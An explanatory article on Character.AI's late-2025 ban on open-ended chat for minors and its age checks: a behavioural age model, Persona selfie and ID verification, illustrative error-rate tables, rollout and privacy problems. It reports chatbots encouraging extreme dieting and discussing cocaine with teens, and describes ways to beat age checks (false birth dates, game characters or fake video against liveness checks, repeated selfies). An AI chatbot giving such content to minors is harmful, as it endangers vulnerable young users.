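# Character.AI's age checks for its under-18 chat ban: the in-house model and Persona

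## From declared birthdays to a ban on open-ended chat, 2022 to October 2025

Character.AI is an online service where people talk with chatbots that play characters, including figures from films or games, celebrities, historical people and characters invented by users. On 29 October 2025, its owner, Character Technologies, announced that users under 18 would lose the service's main feature, open-ended conversation with characters, by 25 November. Until then, the company had relied on users to state their own age. Because minors could get around the ban by entering an earlier year of birth, the company also announced age checks. An in-house model would estimate which users were under 18, and adults who disputed the result could verify their age with a selfie or ID check through Persona, an outside identity company.

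Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, engineers who had worked on conversational AI at Google, founded Character Technologies in 2021. Its website opened in September 2022 and its phone apps followed in May 2023, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) in the state's lawsuit against the company. The service is free, and a $9.99 monthly subscription adds features such as characters with better memory. By August 2025 it reportedly had more than 100 million characters, and users spent over 2 billion minutes a month chatting with them.

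Anyone can make a character by writing a name, a description and some sample dialogue. When a user sends the character a message, a language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next) generates a reply the character might plausibly give, based on the description and the conversation so far. The conversation can go on for months, and since June 2024 users have also been able to hold it aloud. This kind of exchange, with no script or set ending, is called open-ended chat. Nobody at the company sees a reply before the user does.

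### Ways of establishing a user's age

Age assurance is any method of finding out how old a user is. Methods differ in how much they require of the user and how much confidence they provide, and they fall roughly into three grades.

Self-declaration is the lightest form of age check. The user enters a birth date at sign-up, which takes a few seconds, and the service doesn't verify it. This stops only underage users who are honest or who don't realise that the answer matters.

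Age estimation means estimating a user's age instead of relying on the age they declare. The estimate can be based on how someone uses their account or on a selfie. With a selfie, the method is called facial age estimation, and software estimates the person's age from their face without identifying them. Some adults are misclassified as minors and some minors as adults. These errors are most likely near the cutoff, because 17-year-olds and 19-year-olds look and behave much alike.

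ID verification gets the user's age from a government-issued document. It is the most exact of these methods, but the user must have one and be willing to show it to a company.

For its first three years, Character.AI relied only on self-declared age. Until late 2025, according to the Kentucky Attorney General, users could enter any birth date and the company did not check it. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, gives a minimum age of 16 in its guide to the service and warns that users can easily enter a fake age.

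### Safeguards that depended on the birth date

Character.AI began adding protections for younger users on 22 October 2024, the day Megan Garcia filed the first wrongful-death lawsuit against it, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after a long and partly sexual attachment to characters on the service. The company's safety update that day included, for users in general, a pop-up directing people to a suicide-prevention line when they typed certain phrases, a revised reminder that the character is not a real person, and a notice after an hour's session. For minors, the company also changed the underlying models to make sensitive or suggestive replies less likely. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* describes the aim as blocking sexual dialogue between minors and chatbots.

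In December 2024 the company further separated minors from adults by giving users who had declared an age under 18 their own version of the model. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reported the change. The company also set out to limit these users to characters that its trust and safety staff had reviewed, and stopped them from publishing characters of their own.

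Parental Insights followed in March 2025. It gave parents a weekly report with their teenager's average daily time on the service, the characters the teenager talked to most, and the time spent with each. The report did not include the conversations.

Each of these protections for minors depended on the birth date entered on the account. A 15-year-old who entered a date that made her 19 got the adult model and the full range of characters, and the company had no other check that might have caught her. Parental Insights could report only on an account that the parent knew about. Journalists soon pointed out that a teenager could stop the weekly reports by changing an email address, and the Kentucky Attorney General adds that a teenager could avoid the restrictions altogether by opening a new account with a false birthday. Tighter restrictions on the teen version also gave teenagers more reason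 to claim to be adults.

Giving an honest birth date did not guarantee much protection either. In November 2024, shortly before the December changes, a reporter using an account with a declared age of 16 talked to a character that encouraged extreme dieting. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, the platform's warning appeared only after the harmful exchange and did not end the conversation.

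### How many users said they were minors

By 13 March 2025, people in the United States had created more than 21.6 million Character.AI accounts, more than 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. Kentucky's complaint took these figures from the company's records. A public copy of the complaint omits them, but *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a coalition of states repeated them in a court notice in October 2026.

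That is a little under 10 percent, close to the figure the company gave when it announced the ban. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that less than 10 percent of its roughly 20 million monthly users declared themselves under 18, according to the news report *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. The first figure covers every US account ever opened and the second covers people active in a given month, but they agree because both rely on the ages users declared.

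Neither figure gives the number of minors on the service. SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote that the ban would cause about 10 percent of users to leave the app, which assumes that the declared share of minors was the true share and that minors who could no longer chat would leave. The true share could well have been higher, because minors had reasons to claim to be adults and adults had little reason to claim to be minors. The states made a similar argument in their 2026 notice. They thought the lack of checks from 2022 through 2025 made it likely that "significant under-18 user data was misclassified as adult data" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

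### Lawsuits and regulators' questions

Seven weeks after Garcia's suit, on 9 December 2024, two families sued in a federal court in Texas. One of the parents, A.F., told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that she was the second person in the country to bring a product liability suit against an AI company for endangering a child (*Testimony of A.F*, 2025). Product liability law covers defective goods. In such a suit, the plaintiffs blame the company's design of the service, so they do not have to show that a particular user or employee misbehaved.

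Three more families sued the same week she testified, two in Colorado and one in New York, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. One of the Colorado cases concerned Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who died by suicide in November 2023. The month before, she had told a character that she was going to write a suicide letter.

Several states opened investigations after the Garcia suit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). US senators called for safety measures in April 2025, and in August the Texas attorney general accused Character.AI and Meta of misleading children with claims about mental health. The Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, began an inquiry into chatbots and children in September, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky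 Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. On 28 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Character Technologies announced its ban on open-ended chat for under-18s the next day.

### The announcement of 29 October 2025

The company said in a blog post, *Taking Bold Steps to Keep Teen Users Safe on Character.AI*, that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, they would have a daily time limit that shrank over the following weeks. MLex's *Character.AI to introduce age assurance, block under-18s from general chat* (2025) gives the initial limit as two hours. During those weeks, users whom the new system flagged as minors would use the teen version from the year before, according to Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025).

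The same post introduced the age checks. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* describes them as an in-house model used with outside tools such as Persona. The checks were the announcement's largest departure from earlier practice, because the company would now question the birth dates users entered.

Users under 18 could keep their accounts, although several headlines called the change a ban on minors. From 25 November they could no longer create characters or talk to them, but they could still read old conversations. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* adds that they could also continue generating images, within safety limits. The company promised an under-18 experience with new things to make, such as videos, stories and streams featuring characters (Fortune, 2025).

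The main substitute became Stories, a form of structured interactive fiction in which the user picks characters and sets up a scenario for them to act out with each other. The user directs a plot instead of confiding in a partner, which removes much of what the lawsuits complained of. But the format doesn't restrict what the plots may contain, and the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that Stories showed minors explicit and romantic relationships as well as violence.

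To explain the ban, the company cited recent news reports, questions from regulators, and feedback from safety experts and parents. In a passage that SiliconANGLE quotes, it said people were asking what teenagers might encounter in a chat and how open-ended chat in general might affect them, "even when content controls work perfectly". The second concern was new. A separate model and a reviewed list of characters are meant to keep bad material out of a conversation, but they don't help a teenager whose problem is that he would rather talk to a character than to anyone else. If that is the danger, the only remedy is to limit the conversation itself.

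### The company's motives

Anand presented the decision as leadership. He told *The New York Times* that the company was taking "a very bold step", that chatbots were not the way to entertain teenagers, and that there were better ways to serve them. eWeek quoted him as hoping the decision would raise the bar for everybody else. He also said the company would keep to it despite any backlash from users.

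Futurism's *Scratch That* objected that the post did not mention the lawsuits or cite any internal safety research, and noted that Anand had declined to comment on the suits. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reported that the ban followed pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits. Meetali Jain, a lawyer who has represented families suing the company, doubted both its motive and its substitute for open-ended chat. Watwe reported in *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that Jain said the company had talked of offering minors other kinds of entertainment without explaining what that meant. She thought the suits had so far revealed only "the tip of the iceberg".

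The dates give the critics some support. The first safety update appeared on the day Garcia sued. The teen restrictions of 12 December 2024 came three days after the Texas suit, and the ban came six weeks after the suits of September 2025 and a day after the senators' bill. But a company does not build a separate model in three days, so some of the work must have been under way already. The company's silence about the lawsuits is also weak evidence, because a defendant has good legal reasons not to discuss a case in a blog post. The company did list regulators among its reasons, so the two accounts overlap more than the tone of the coverage suggests. The company's failure to publish research is harder to excuse. It had three years of conversations with users who had declared themselves minors, but it published nothing from them to explain why it had judged open-ended chat acceptable for teenagers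 until that autumn and then changed its mind.

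## How the check worked: the in-house model first, then Persona

Character.AI's age model first assessed each account using data the company could obtain without asking the user. The company used Persona only when a user disputed the result. It expected the model to settle most cases, so whether a minor kept open-ended chat depended mainly on the model.

### One account, step by step

The age model estimates from a user's account whether she is under 18. The company planned to run both new and existing users through the model, according to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*, so a 24-year-old American who has used the service for a year would be checked even if her account has an adult birth date.

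If the model classed a user as an adult, she saw no age-check prompt. PiunikaWeb's *Character AI age verification rollout currently restricted to US* (2025) reported that Character.AI's support document told these users they did not need to do anything.

If the model classes a user as under 18, the company moves her to the restricted version at once. A Character.AI employee described this step on Reddit, according to an earlier PiunikaWeb article (2025). She then has to prove her age to regain full access. From 25 November 2025, the restricted version had no open-ended chat.

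A user who thinks she has been put in the wrong age group can send a selfie to Persona, whose software estimates her age from her face. If she is clearly an adult, she gets the full service back. If the selfie doesn't settle it, Persona asks for a government-issued ID. Character.AI says it never sees the ID and that Persona deletes it after a week. If the user still disagrees with the result, she can write to Character.AI's support staff.

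If the in-house model takes a 15-year-old for an adult, he sees no prompt and has no reason to object, so Persona never examines him. The selfie and ID checks can therefore correct only one kind of mistake, an adult wrongly flagged as a minor. They can also introduce mistakes, since a minor whom the model correctly flagged can object too and may get through.

### What the age model used

The company described the model's inputs only briefly. Its support page lists "login info, activity on the platform, and some signals from third parties", as quoted in *Age Assurance Online*, a technical report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026).

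Press reports were more specific. The Verge wrote that the model considers the types of characters a user chooses to chat with, along with other data. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* mentions conversations on the platform and information from connected social media accounts. Mashable's *Character.AI* (2025), which draws on an interview with Anand, gives the example of a verified over-18 account on another platform. The company's three categories are broad enough to cover all of these, but the quoted support page text does not confirm any of them.

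Most of these signals are only indirect evidence of age. Plenty of adults talk to characters from children's cartoons, and plenty of teenagers talk to characters from films made for adults. A verified account elsewhere is much stronger evidence, but only some users have one, and the company has to connect it to the right person.

Anand said on Reddit that the company was also working with the Google Play and Google sign-in teams to use their existing age checks. According to PiunikaWeb, the aim was to reduce the number of adults the model wrongly flagged because of their behaviour. This could help only people who reached the service through Google.

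New accounts are harder to judge because a system that relies on behaviour needs enough activity to assess. Until then, the user gets whatever access the service grants by default. YouTube, for example, gives people who declare themselves adults its unrestricted version and restricts them later if their activity suggests otherwise. For this reason, Rescorla and colleagues consider behavioural signals less suitable as the primary check, though possibly useful as a backup. Character.AI made them the primary check, and it does not appear to have explained how much activity the model needed or which version new users got in the meantime.

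### What the company did not publish

Character.AI does not appear to have published the model's training data, decision threshold or error rates, or any outside audit. The day after the announcement, Megan Garcia called the age-verification plan "meaningless without transparency of how this will be achieved", as Watwe reported. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a similar complaint from Meetali Jain, who said the company had not explained how it would put age verification into practice or protect privacy. The later support document explained the steps a user would go through, but not how often the model was wrong.

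Developers usually train a model like this on accounts whose owners' ages are known, so that it learns which patterns go with which age. Character.AI had few reliable ages, because it had mostly birth dates that users had typed in. If it trained on those, a 15-year-old who claimed to be 19 would have been labeled an adult, and the model would have learned to treat accounts like hers as adult accounts. Testing has the same problem, since a model could agree with declared ages 95 percent of the time and still miss most of the minors who lied. The company could have corrected for this with ages confirmed elsewhere, but it has not said whether it did.

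Anand told The Verge that the company could not know the "real numbers" of minors until it began using the model. Even then, it would have had only the model's count, including its mistakes. He also said that someone can always get around any age check, and that the goal was better accuracy rather than 100 percent accuracy. That goal is reasonable, but without error rates, nobody outside the company could tell how much better the model was than a typed birthday.

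Other platforms have also disclosed little. Rescorla and colleagues found little independent research on the accuracy of behavioural age estimation. They write that reliable figures would require platforms either to share their data and algorithms with evaluators or to run their own tests and submit them to an independent audit.

### A hypothetical example of the two errors

There are no published error rates, so this example uses made-up ones to show what is at stake. Suppose the service has 20 million users, 2 million of them minors, which roughly matches the monthly total and the declared share that eWeek reported. Suppose also that the age model catches 90 percent of minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of adults.

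The model then flags 1.8 million minors and misses 200,000. It also wrongly flags 900,000 adults, 5 percent of the 18 million, so a third of the 2.7 million flagged users are adults. The error rate for adults is half the rate for minors, but there are nine times as many adults, so wrongly flagged adults outnumber missed minors by more than four to one.

A model of this kind usually gives each account a score, such as an estimated probability that the user is under 18, and the company decides how high the score must be before it restricts the account. Lowering this threshold catches more minors but also flags more adults, and raising it does the reverse. The table shows three possible thresholds for the same imaginary model.

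| Threshold (hypothetical) | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: catches 75% of minors, flags 1% of adults | 1,500,000 | 500,000 | 180,000 | 11% |
| Middle: catches 90% of minors, flags 5% of adults | 1,800,000 | 200,000 | 900,000 | 33% |
| Low: catches 95% of minors, flags 10% of adults | 1,900,000 | 100,000 | 1,800,000 | 49% |

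Each time the threshold is lowered, the model flags more adults for each extra minor it catches. Going from the high threshold to the middle one catches 300,000 more minors and flags 720,000 more adults, or 2.4 adults for each extra minor. Going from the middle to the low one catches 100,000 more minors and flags 900,000 more adults, or nine for each extra minor. The numbers depend on the invented rates, but the pattern is common because the minors still missed at a low threshold are the ones whose accounts look most like adults'.

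The results also depend on the actual number of minors. If there were 4 million, the middle setting would miss 400,000 of them, and adults would make up only 18 percent of the people flagged. A company that knows neither the true share of minors nor its own error rates cannot tell from the number of flagged accounts how many minors it missed.

Only a better model or better information about each user can reduce both missed minors and wrongly flagged adults at the same time. Google's age signals might have done this for some accounts. Persona's checks let adults correct a wrong flag afterward, which reduces the harm to them and makes a lower threshold for flagging users easier to defend, as long as those adults are willing and able to use the checks.

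### Estimating age from a selfie

Facial age estimation software is trained on many photographs of people whose ages are known. Given a new face, it estimates the person's age or assigns probabilities to different ages. Its accuracy is usually measured by mean absolute error, which is the average number of years between the estimated and true ages, whether the estimates are too high or too low.

NIST, the US government's standards institute, runs a continuing test of this software. In 2014 the most accurate algorithm had a mean absolute error of 4.3 years. By 2025 NIST had tested 33 systems, and the best had an error of 2.7 years on photographs of visa applicants, as Rescorla and colleagues report. The software is more accurate with better pictures. Software from the British company Yoti had an error of 2.63 years for 18-year-olds in NIST's test, but about one year in two other evaluations,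 one of which used higher-quality images from mobile phones.

Even an error of one year matters when separating 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds. In an Australian government trial, Yoti's software, set to accept anyone it estimated to be at least 18, accepted a quarter of 17-year-olds and rejected more than half of 18-year-olds. Faces differ too little between those ages for any setting to separate the two groups cleanly.

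Services that want to keep minors out therefore usually set the pass mark above 18. The Australian trial described a margin of two years as typical, and Yoti recommends three to five years for uses such as gambling. With a two-year margin, a user passes only if the software estimates her age to be at least 20. This keeps out most 17-year-olds but also turns away many 18- and 19-year-olds, who then need another way to prove their age. Character.AI does not appear to have disclosed the pass mark for its selfie check.

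NIST has also tested age estimation with a wide margin, following the "Challenge 25" rule that some shops use for alcohol, under which anyone who looks younger than 25 must show ID. In one round of results, the best algorithm, from the German company Dermalog, wrongly let through about 1.7 percent of underage people, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. If all 1.8 million flagged minors in the hypothetical example sent in selfies, that rate would return about 31,000 of them to the adult version. Even with a selfie check that accurate, most of the minors on the adult version would be the 200,000 the age model had already missed.

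Errors also vary between groups. Rescorla and colleagues report higher accuracy for people with lighter skin, and usually for men. Biometric Update found that these gaps were narrowing among the algorithms newly submitted for that round. A larger error made it more likely that an adult Character.AI user would have to show ID, or that a minor would pass as an adult.

These figures describe the technology in general, and Persona uses its own estimation software. Its documentation refers to "multiple independent evaluations" of that software, so outsiders do seem to have measured it. But even a good test result would not give the error rate at Character.AI, which would depend on the pass mark, the quality of users' cameras and the mix of people who objected, all of whom the age model had already judged to be under 18.

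### Liveness checks

A selfie check has to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera, because otherwise a 15-year-old could hold up a photograph of his father. A liveness check looks for signs that the face is physically present, and may ask the user to move or change expression. Persona's *Verifying Age*, a guide for its business customers, lists checks for this kind of deception as part of the company's selfie estimation.

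Users of the chat service Discord got past one such check by pointing the camera at a video-game character on a screen and making the character pull the required faces. A more technical method is to bypass the camera and feed a fake video straight into the software. Character.AI has both phone apps and a website. Apps can partly guard against fake video by confirming that they are running on an unmodified device, but Rescorla and colleagues write that websites have no equivalent protection.

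The simplest way to beat the age check is to try again. In a NIST test, 13 algorithms estimated the age of the same 58-year-old man in each frame of a one-minute video, and the estimates varied from frame to frame. A 17-year-old whose estimate fell just below the pass mark might therefore pass after changing the lighting or putting on glasses. To prevent this, the checking company would have to keep records of people who had failed, many of them children.

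### What an ID check adds

A government-issued document replaces the estimate with a date of birth. Persona's software checks that the document looks genuine, reads the date and can compare the photograph with a selfie to confirm that it belongs to the user. This can show whether someone close to 18 is old enough, which no face software can do. The remaining weaknesses are mostly fake and borrowed documents, though the selfie comparison makes borrowed ones harder to use.

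The drawback is that an ID reveals more than a selfie, usually a name and often an address. Young adults are the most likely to reach this stage because they are the ones who fall below a raised pass mark.

Character.AI's sequence closely follows Persona's general advice to start with checks that require little from the user and move to ID only when necessary. Persona's guide gives the example of someone using a service for adults whose face suggests an age of 18.1. Rescorla and colleagues prefer to let users choose among the available methods, since people differ in what they consider private. A fixed sequence doesn't offer that choice to someone who would readily show a driving licence but objects to having software analyse her face.

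### Comparison with OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI began introducing a similar system for ChatGPT in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model considers how long an account has existed, the times of day when it is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user talks about. Adults whom the model wrongly flags as under 18 can verify their age through Persona, which may ask for a selfie, an ID or both, depending on the country.

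OpenAI disclosed somewhat more about how its system treats uncertain cases. When it is not confident of a user's age, it applies the safer version. Users who have access to verification can also verify their age through Persona before the model flags them, and OpenAI then stops predicting their age. But neither document gives an error rate.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's system had at times classed about 12 percent of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million people. At the same rate, 240,000 of the 2 million minors in the hypothetical example would be missed, slightly more than the 200,000 assumed there.

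The comparison shows that a miss rate of around 10 percent is plausible for a large company with a lot of data. It does not give Character.AI's rate, since the two models used different information about different users. Judging OpenAI's system would also require a matching figure for adults, which the report does not include. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version but does not establish how common this was.

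Wrongly flagging an adult as a minor also has different consequences on the two services. The adult can still use ChatGPT, with limits on sexual role-play and other sensitive material, but loses the main feature of Character.AI. Minors lose it too, which gives them a stronger motive to get around the check. Rescorla and colleagues say of age assurance in general that minors have less reason to evade a system that adjusts their experience than one that shuts them out of something they want.

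## Rollout and privacy complaints, from November 2025

Character.AI introduced its age checks one country at a time. At the end of October 2025, Anand wrote on Reddit that the United States would come first and other countries would follow over the next few months, PiunikaWeb reported. On the deadline of 25 November, only some users in the United States were getting the checks.

### The rollout outside the United States

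Users in other countries saw no change. One in Brazil posted on Reddit that the app was working normally, and people in New Zealand and Canada replied that theirs was too. The company confirmed in its support document that the checks were not yet available to them and that they didn't need to do anything, according to PiunikaWeb. The document included no date for the next countries.

The clearest record from another country comes from Australia, where the online safety regulator, eSafety, sent the company formal questions on 16 October 2025, two weeks before the company announced the ban. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* concluded that Character.AI had no robust age assurance in Australia between July and September 2025. Before publication, the company reported that it had introduced age assurance for Australian users in early 2026. eSafety noted that the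 company had also ended chat for Australian users under 18 then. In the regulator's survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 5 percent had ever used Character.AI, which would be about 125,000 of the roughly 2.5 million Australian children of that age.

The eSafety Guide, the regulator's directory of popular apps, instead gives 25 November 2025 as the date minors lost open-ended chat. That is the date in the company's original announcement, and the guide probably took it from there. The findings are better evidence because they came from a formal inquiry in which the company answered questions about Australia. If they are right, an Australian 15-year-old who had entered her real birth date could still chat for weeks after the announced deadline.

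Australian law changed at about the same time. Since 9 March 2026, companion chatbots there have had to stop generating sexually explicit material for children or use appropriate age assurance. eSafety says a company that breaches a direction to comply can face a civil penalty of up to $49.5 million. Anand had promised checks abroad months earlier, though the new rules may have made Character.AI act faster.

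It is less clear whether users in Britain faced age checks. According to Hwb's guide for Welsh families, which was still online in August 2026, the service had no age verification and the company was "working to ban" under-18s from open-ended chat. The guide is undated. It describes Stories, so it was written or revised after the company began replacing chat for minors, but it may describe the service as it was in the winter. It is therefore weak evidence that British users still faced no checks in August.

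British law was also unsettled. In February 2026 the government said it would make all AI chatbot providers follow the illegal-content duties in the Online Safety Act. On 2 March it opened a consultation that asked, among other things, whether chatbots needed stronger age assurance (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026). Character.AI would not have needed a new supplier for Britain, since Reddit was already using Persona there in 2025.

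By late 2026, the checks had reached at least the United States and Australia. The company had promised a worldwide rollout, but that doesn't mean it completed one.

### Adults who were warned but could not verify

About a week before the deadline, adults began posting that Character.AI had warned them they would soon lose access to chat. Many could not find a way to prove their age. Dwayne Cubbins of PiunikaWeb described a paying subscriber who said they were 18 and posted a screenshot of the warning. Another adult had received the verification pop-up, but the app had no tab for completing the check. Users tried logging out, clearing website data and updating the app, but the option still did not appear.

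A community moderator referred them to a support article. According to the article, the feature was arriving gradually, and users who had not yet received the pop-up would not see the setting and did not need to act. Cubbins pointed out that this did not explain why the company was warning adults about losing chat before it let them verify their age.

One possible explanation is that the company sent the same reminder to many accounts, including some the age model had not flagged. Users suggested checking whether an account had been flagged by chatting for two hours without stopping. Flagged users already had a daily limit of two hours or less, so anyone who got past two hours probably had not been flagged, though they could still be flagged later.

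These posts establish that the problem occurred, but not how common it was, because people who get a worrying notice are far more likely to post than people who don't. Readers also couldn't confirm that every complainant was an adult, since a 16-year-old who wanted to keep chatting would have had good reason to write the same thing. The subscriber reported being born in 2007. Most people born that year were 18 by mid-November 2025, but those with birthdays in late November or December were still 17.

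After the deadline, PiunikaWeb was still reporting that the system had flagged adults and given them no option to verify with an ID. The company told people in the wrong age group to file a support ticket. Some adults found the option under Advanced in the app's settings. Others never saw a prompt, probably because the age model had already classed them as adults.

Evidence from 2026 is more limited. RoboRhythms' *Character AI Age Verification When the Selfie Locks You Out* describes adults who were still locked out and puts the wait for a support ticket at 3 to 14 days, during which the user can't chat. RoboRhythms is a blog that steers readers toward competing services, so it has a reason to make the process sound bad. Its figures are best read as a rough account of what some users experienced.

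The company could have avoided much of the trouble in November by making verification available to every American user before it sent the warnings. A gradual release is a sensible way to catch faults in new software, but the deadline was fixed and not every user could appeal yet.

### Estimating the age of every user

The age model has to assess adults as well to find minors, so even adults who are never asked to verify their age have their activity analyzed for signs that they are children. That activity can be very personal, because people use the service to talk about their relationships, health and feelings. Even a list of the characters someone talks to could suggest that they are lonely or reveal whom they are attracted to.

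Character.AI replied that most users would not have to provide anything new. This is a good answer to the complaint that age checks are a burden, but a weaker one to the complaint about profiling, which concerns a new use of information the company already had. The model's third-party signals also complicate the claim, since they may be new to Character.AI even if users do nothing to supply them.

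It is unclear how much the age model added to the existing loss of privacy. Character.AI told eSafety that it was already using people's conversations to improve its language models. Terms.Law (2026), an automated review of the privacy policy that took effect on 1 July 2026, lists chats, voice recordings, interests and data from advertising platforms among the information the company collects. According to the review, the policy also allows the company to draw inferences about users and tailor advertising. Anyone who objects to having their age estimated from their chats has at least as much reason to object to these other uses. The obvious alternative, an ID check for every user, would collect more sensitive information from many more people.

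Another concern is that a company might estimate ages for safety and then use the results for other purposes. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* criticized Character.AI's vague terms on data sharing and warned that age data could be used to target ads. It seems to have appeared before Character.AI announced its checks, so it did not assess the system the company built. There is no evidence here that the company used its age estimates for advertising. A clear promise not to do so would have answered the objection, but Terms.Law's summary of the policy doesn't include one.

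According to Terms.Law, the policy sets no fixed retention periods and lets the company keep data for as long as its purposes require. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, found that the policy still carried its July date on 21 October 2026, after the company had announced its bankruptcy. Andelka Phillips, a law scholar at the University of Leicester, warned in *The Ticker Tape*, a piece for the Foundation for Information Policy Research, that the company had built up "a vast collection of sensitive data" from conversations. The piece covers companion chatbots and the possible sale of their data, and does not discuss the age checks. The company later found a buyer, and Bradbury (2026) reported in *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* that adults' chat histories would pass to the new owner if the court approved the sale.

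### What happens to selfies and IDs

Users who dispute the age model's result have to trust a second company, Persona. They can't change their faces the way they could change a stolen password, and a copy of a driving licence can help someone impersonate its owner. In a privacy complaint reported by Nolan, Meetali Jain objected to Character.AI's lack of detail, not to age limits themselves. She told Watwe that the product should have had age limits from its release.

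Character.AI soon gave some of that detail. It promised that it would never see users' IDs and that Persona would delete them after a week. These limits are meaningful because they keep the IDs away from the company that holds the chats and give a thief only a week to steal each one.

But both statements are about IDs, and most people who used Persona would have started with a selfie. The assurances that PiunikaWeb reported do not cover when selfies are deleted or whether Character.AI could see them. The July 2026 privacy policy does not appear to settle the question. Terms.Law's automated summary of the policy lists images that users post among the data covered, but not selfies taken for an age check or identity documents. This could be because Persona alone handles them, or because the summary missed a relevant clause. By contrast, OpenAI, which uses Persona for ChatGPT, states that it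 receives neither the ID nor the selfie.

Persona's guide for its customers recommends "privacy-by-design" and tells businesses that regulators increasingly expect restraint in handling data, especially children's. This general advice doesn't tell users when a selfie will be deleted, which they need to know before deciding whether to send one. This matters for minors too, because a 15-year-old whom the age model has correctly flagged may send a selfie in the hope of passing.

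A breach involving Discord shows why people worry about age checks. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that attackers had accessed data held by a customer-service contractor, and that about 70,000 users might have had photos of their government IDs exposed. Discord had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages. The contractor was not Persona, and the breach did not involve Character.AI's checks.

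The Discord case is still relevant to Character.AI because the weak point was the appeals process, and Character.AI also sent users with unresolved disputes to its support staff. The promise to delete IDs after a week covers documents that Persona holds. If an adult attached a photo of her passport to a support ticket, that promise would not clearly apply, and Character.AI would have seen the ID after all.

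### Adults who cannot or will not show an ID

Some wrongly flagged adults whose selfies don't confirm their age have no government-issued ID to send, and others don't want to send theirs to a chatbot company's contractor. A Change.org petition, *Demand character AI respect user privacy and safety*, says that ID checks and face scans expose people to fraud and identity theft, and that the practice "feels predatory". It refers to "character AI applications" in the plural, so it may be about the whole category of apps.

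The petition also objects that developers demand this information although no government requires it. That was broadly true of Character.AI's American checks in November 2025, which the company introduced voluntarily. Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, counted this in the company's favor. She told Watwe that it resembled how the film and video-game industries handle age ratings, and that the First Amendment encourages private companies to make such choices. The comparison is fair for the company's right to set a limit but works less well for privacy, since a cinema clerk who checks an ID hands it straight back.

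Since 1 January 2026, a California law, SB 243, has placed extra duties on companion chatbot operators when they know a user is a minor, according to Terms.Law. Australia's rules followed in March. Neither generally requires services to collect IDs, and services can also comply with Australia's rules by preventing explicit material. But both made it harder to argue that developers had no legal reason to find out which users were children.

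Support tickets and the planned link with Google's age checks might help some wrongly flagged adults, but neither guarantees access for someone who looks young and has no ID or useful Google account. In its own guide, Persona advises businesses to offer "a broad range of solutions" because no single technology is accurate for everyone.

Nobody has published a count of the adults who lost access this way. RoboRhythms reports that more users are moving to services that only ask them to state their age, and attributes this mainly to the inconvenience of the checks and less to privacy concerns. The blog benefits when people switch, but its explanation is plausible, because an adult who wants to continue a story tonight may not wait two weeks for a support ticket, regardless of her view of Persona's deletion policy.

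## Whether minors were kept out: tests, state claims and the 2026 bankruptcy sale

Minors whom the age model misses have no reason to complain, so someone has to look for them, either by trying to get past the checks or by asking teenagers whether they can still chat.

### Tests before and after the deadline

The television program *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on Character.AI on 7 December 2025, 12 days after minors were due to lose open-ended chat. Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman, describing the broadcast in his lawsuit against the company, says researchers logged in with a fake age, clicked past a suicide-prevention message and kept chatting. The company declined an interview but said it had "always prioritized safety for all users".

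This is some evidence that the checks were easy to pass, but Coleman doesn't give the age the researchers entered, the number of accounts they used or the date. He says the investigation took place after the company announced its changes. The announcement was on 29 October, so the researchers may have logged in before 25 November, while the company was still introducing the checks.

The researchers were probably adults. If so, an age model that let them in classified them correctly, and Persona would have done the same if it had examined their faces. To show that the model mistakes minors for adults, a tester would need an account that a real minor had used for long enough to leave a pattern of activity.

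The broadcast does bear on what a new user gets before the model has enough activity to judge their age, which the company left unexplained. If the researchers opened new accounts after the checks began, a false birth date was apparently still enough to start chatting.

Coleman also mentions a character posing as the football player Travis Kelce, which discussed cocaine use with "a teen participant". He doesn't date the exchange, so it is unclear whether the account had gone through the new checks.

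Other tests he cites are older. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, assessed Character.AI in April 2025 and published a wider assessment of chatbots and mental health on 14 November, 11 days before the deadline. The reporter who received dieting advice on an account with a declared age of 16 wrote about it in 2024. These tests concern what young users encountered in chats and cannot show whether the later age checks worked.

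The available surveys also don't show whether the checks kept minors out. In a 2025 Common Sense Media study that Coleman cites, 12 percent of teenagers said they used AI companions for emotional or mental health support, but that figure covers all AI companions, not just Character.AI. The Australian regulator's survey asked children whether they had ever used Character.AI, so it counts a child who stopped in 2024 the same as one who got past the checks in 2026.

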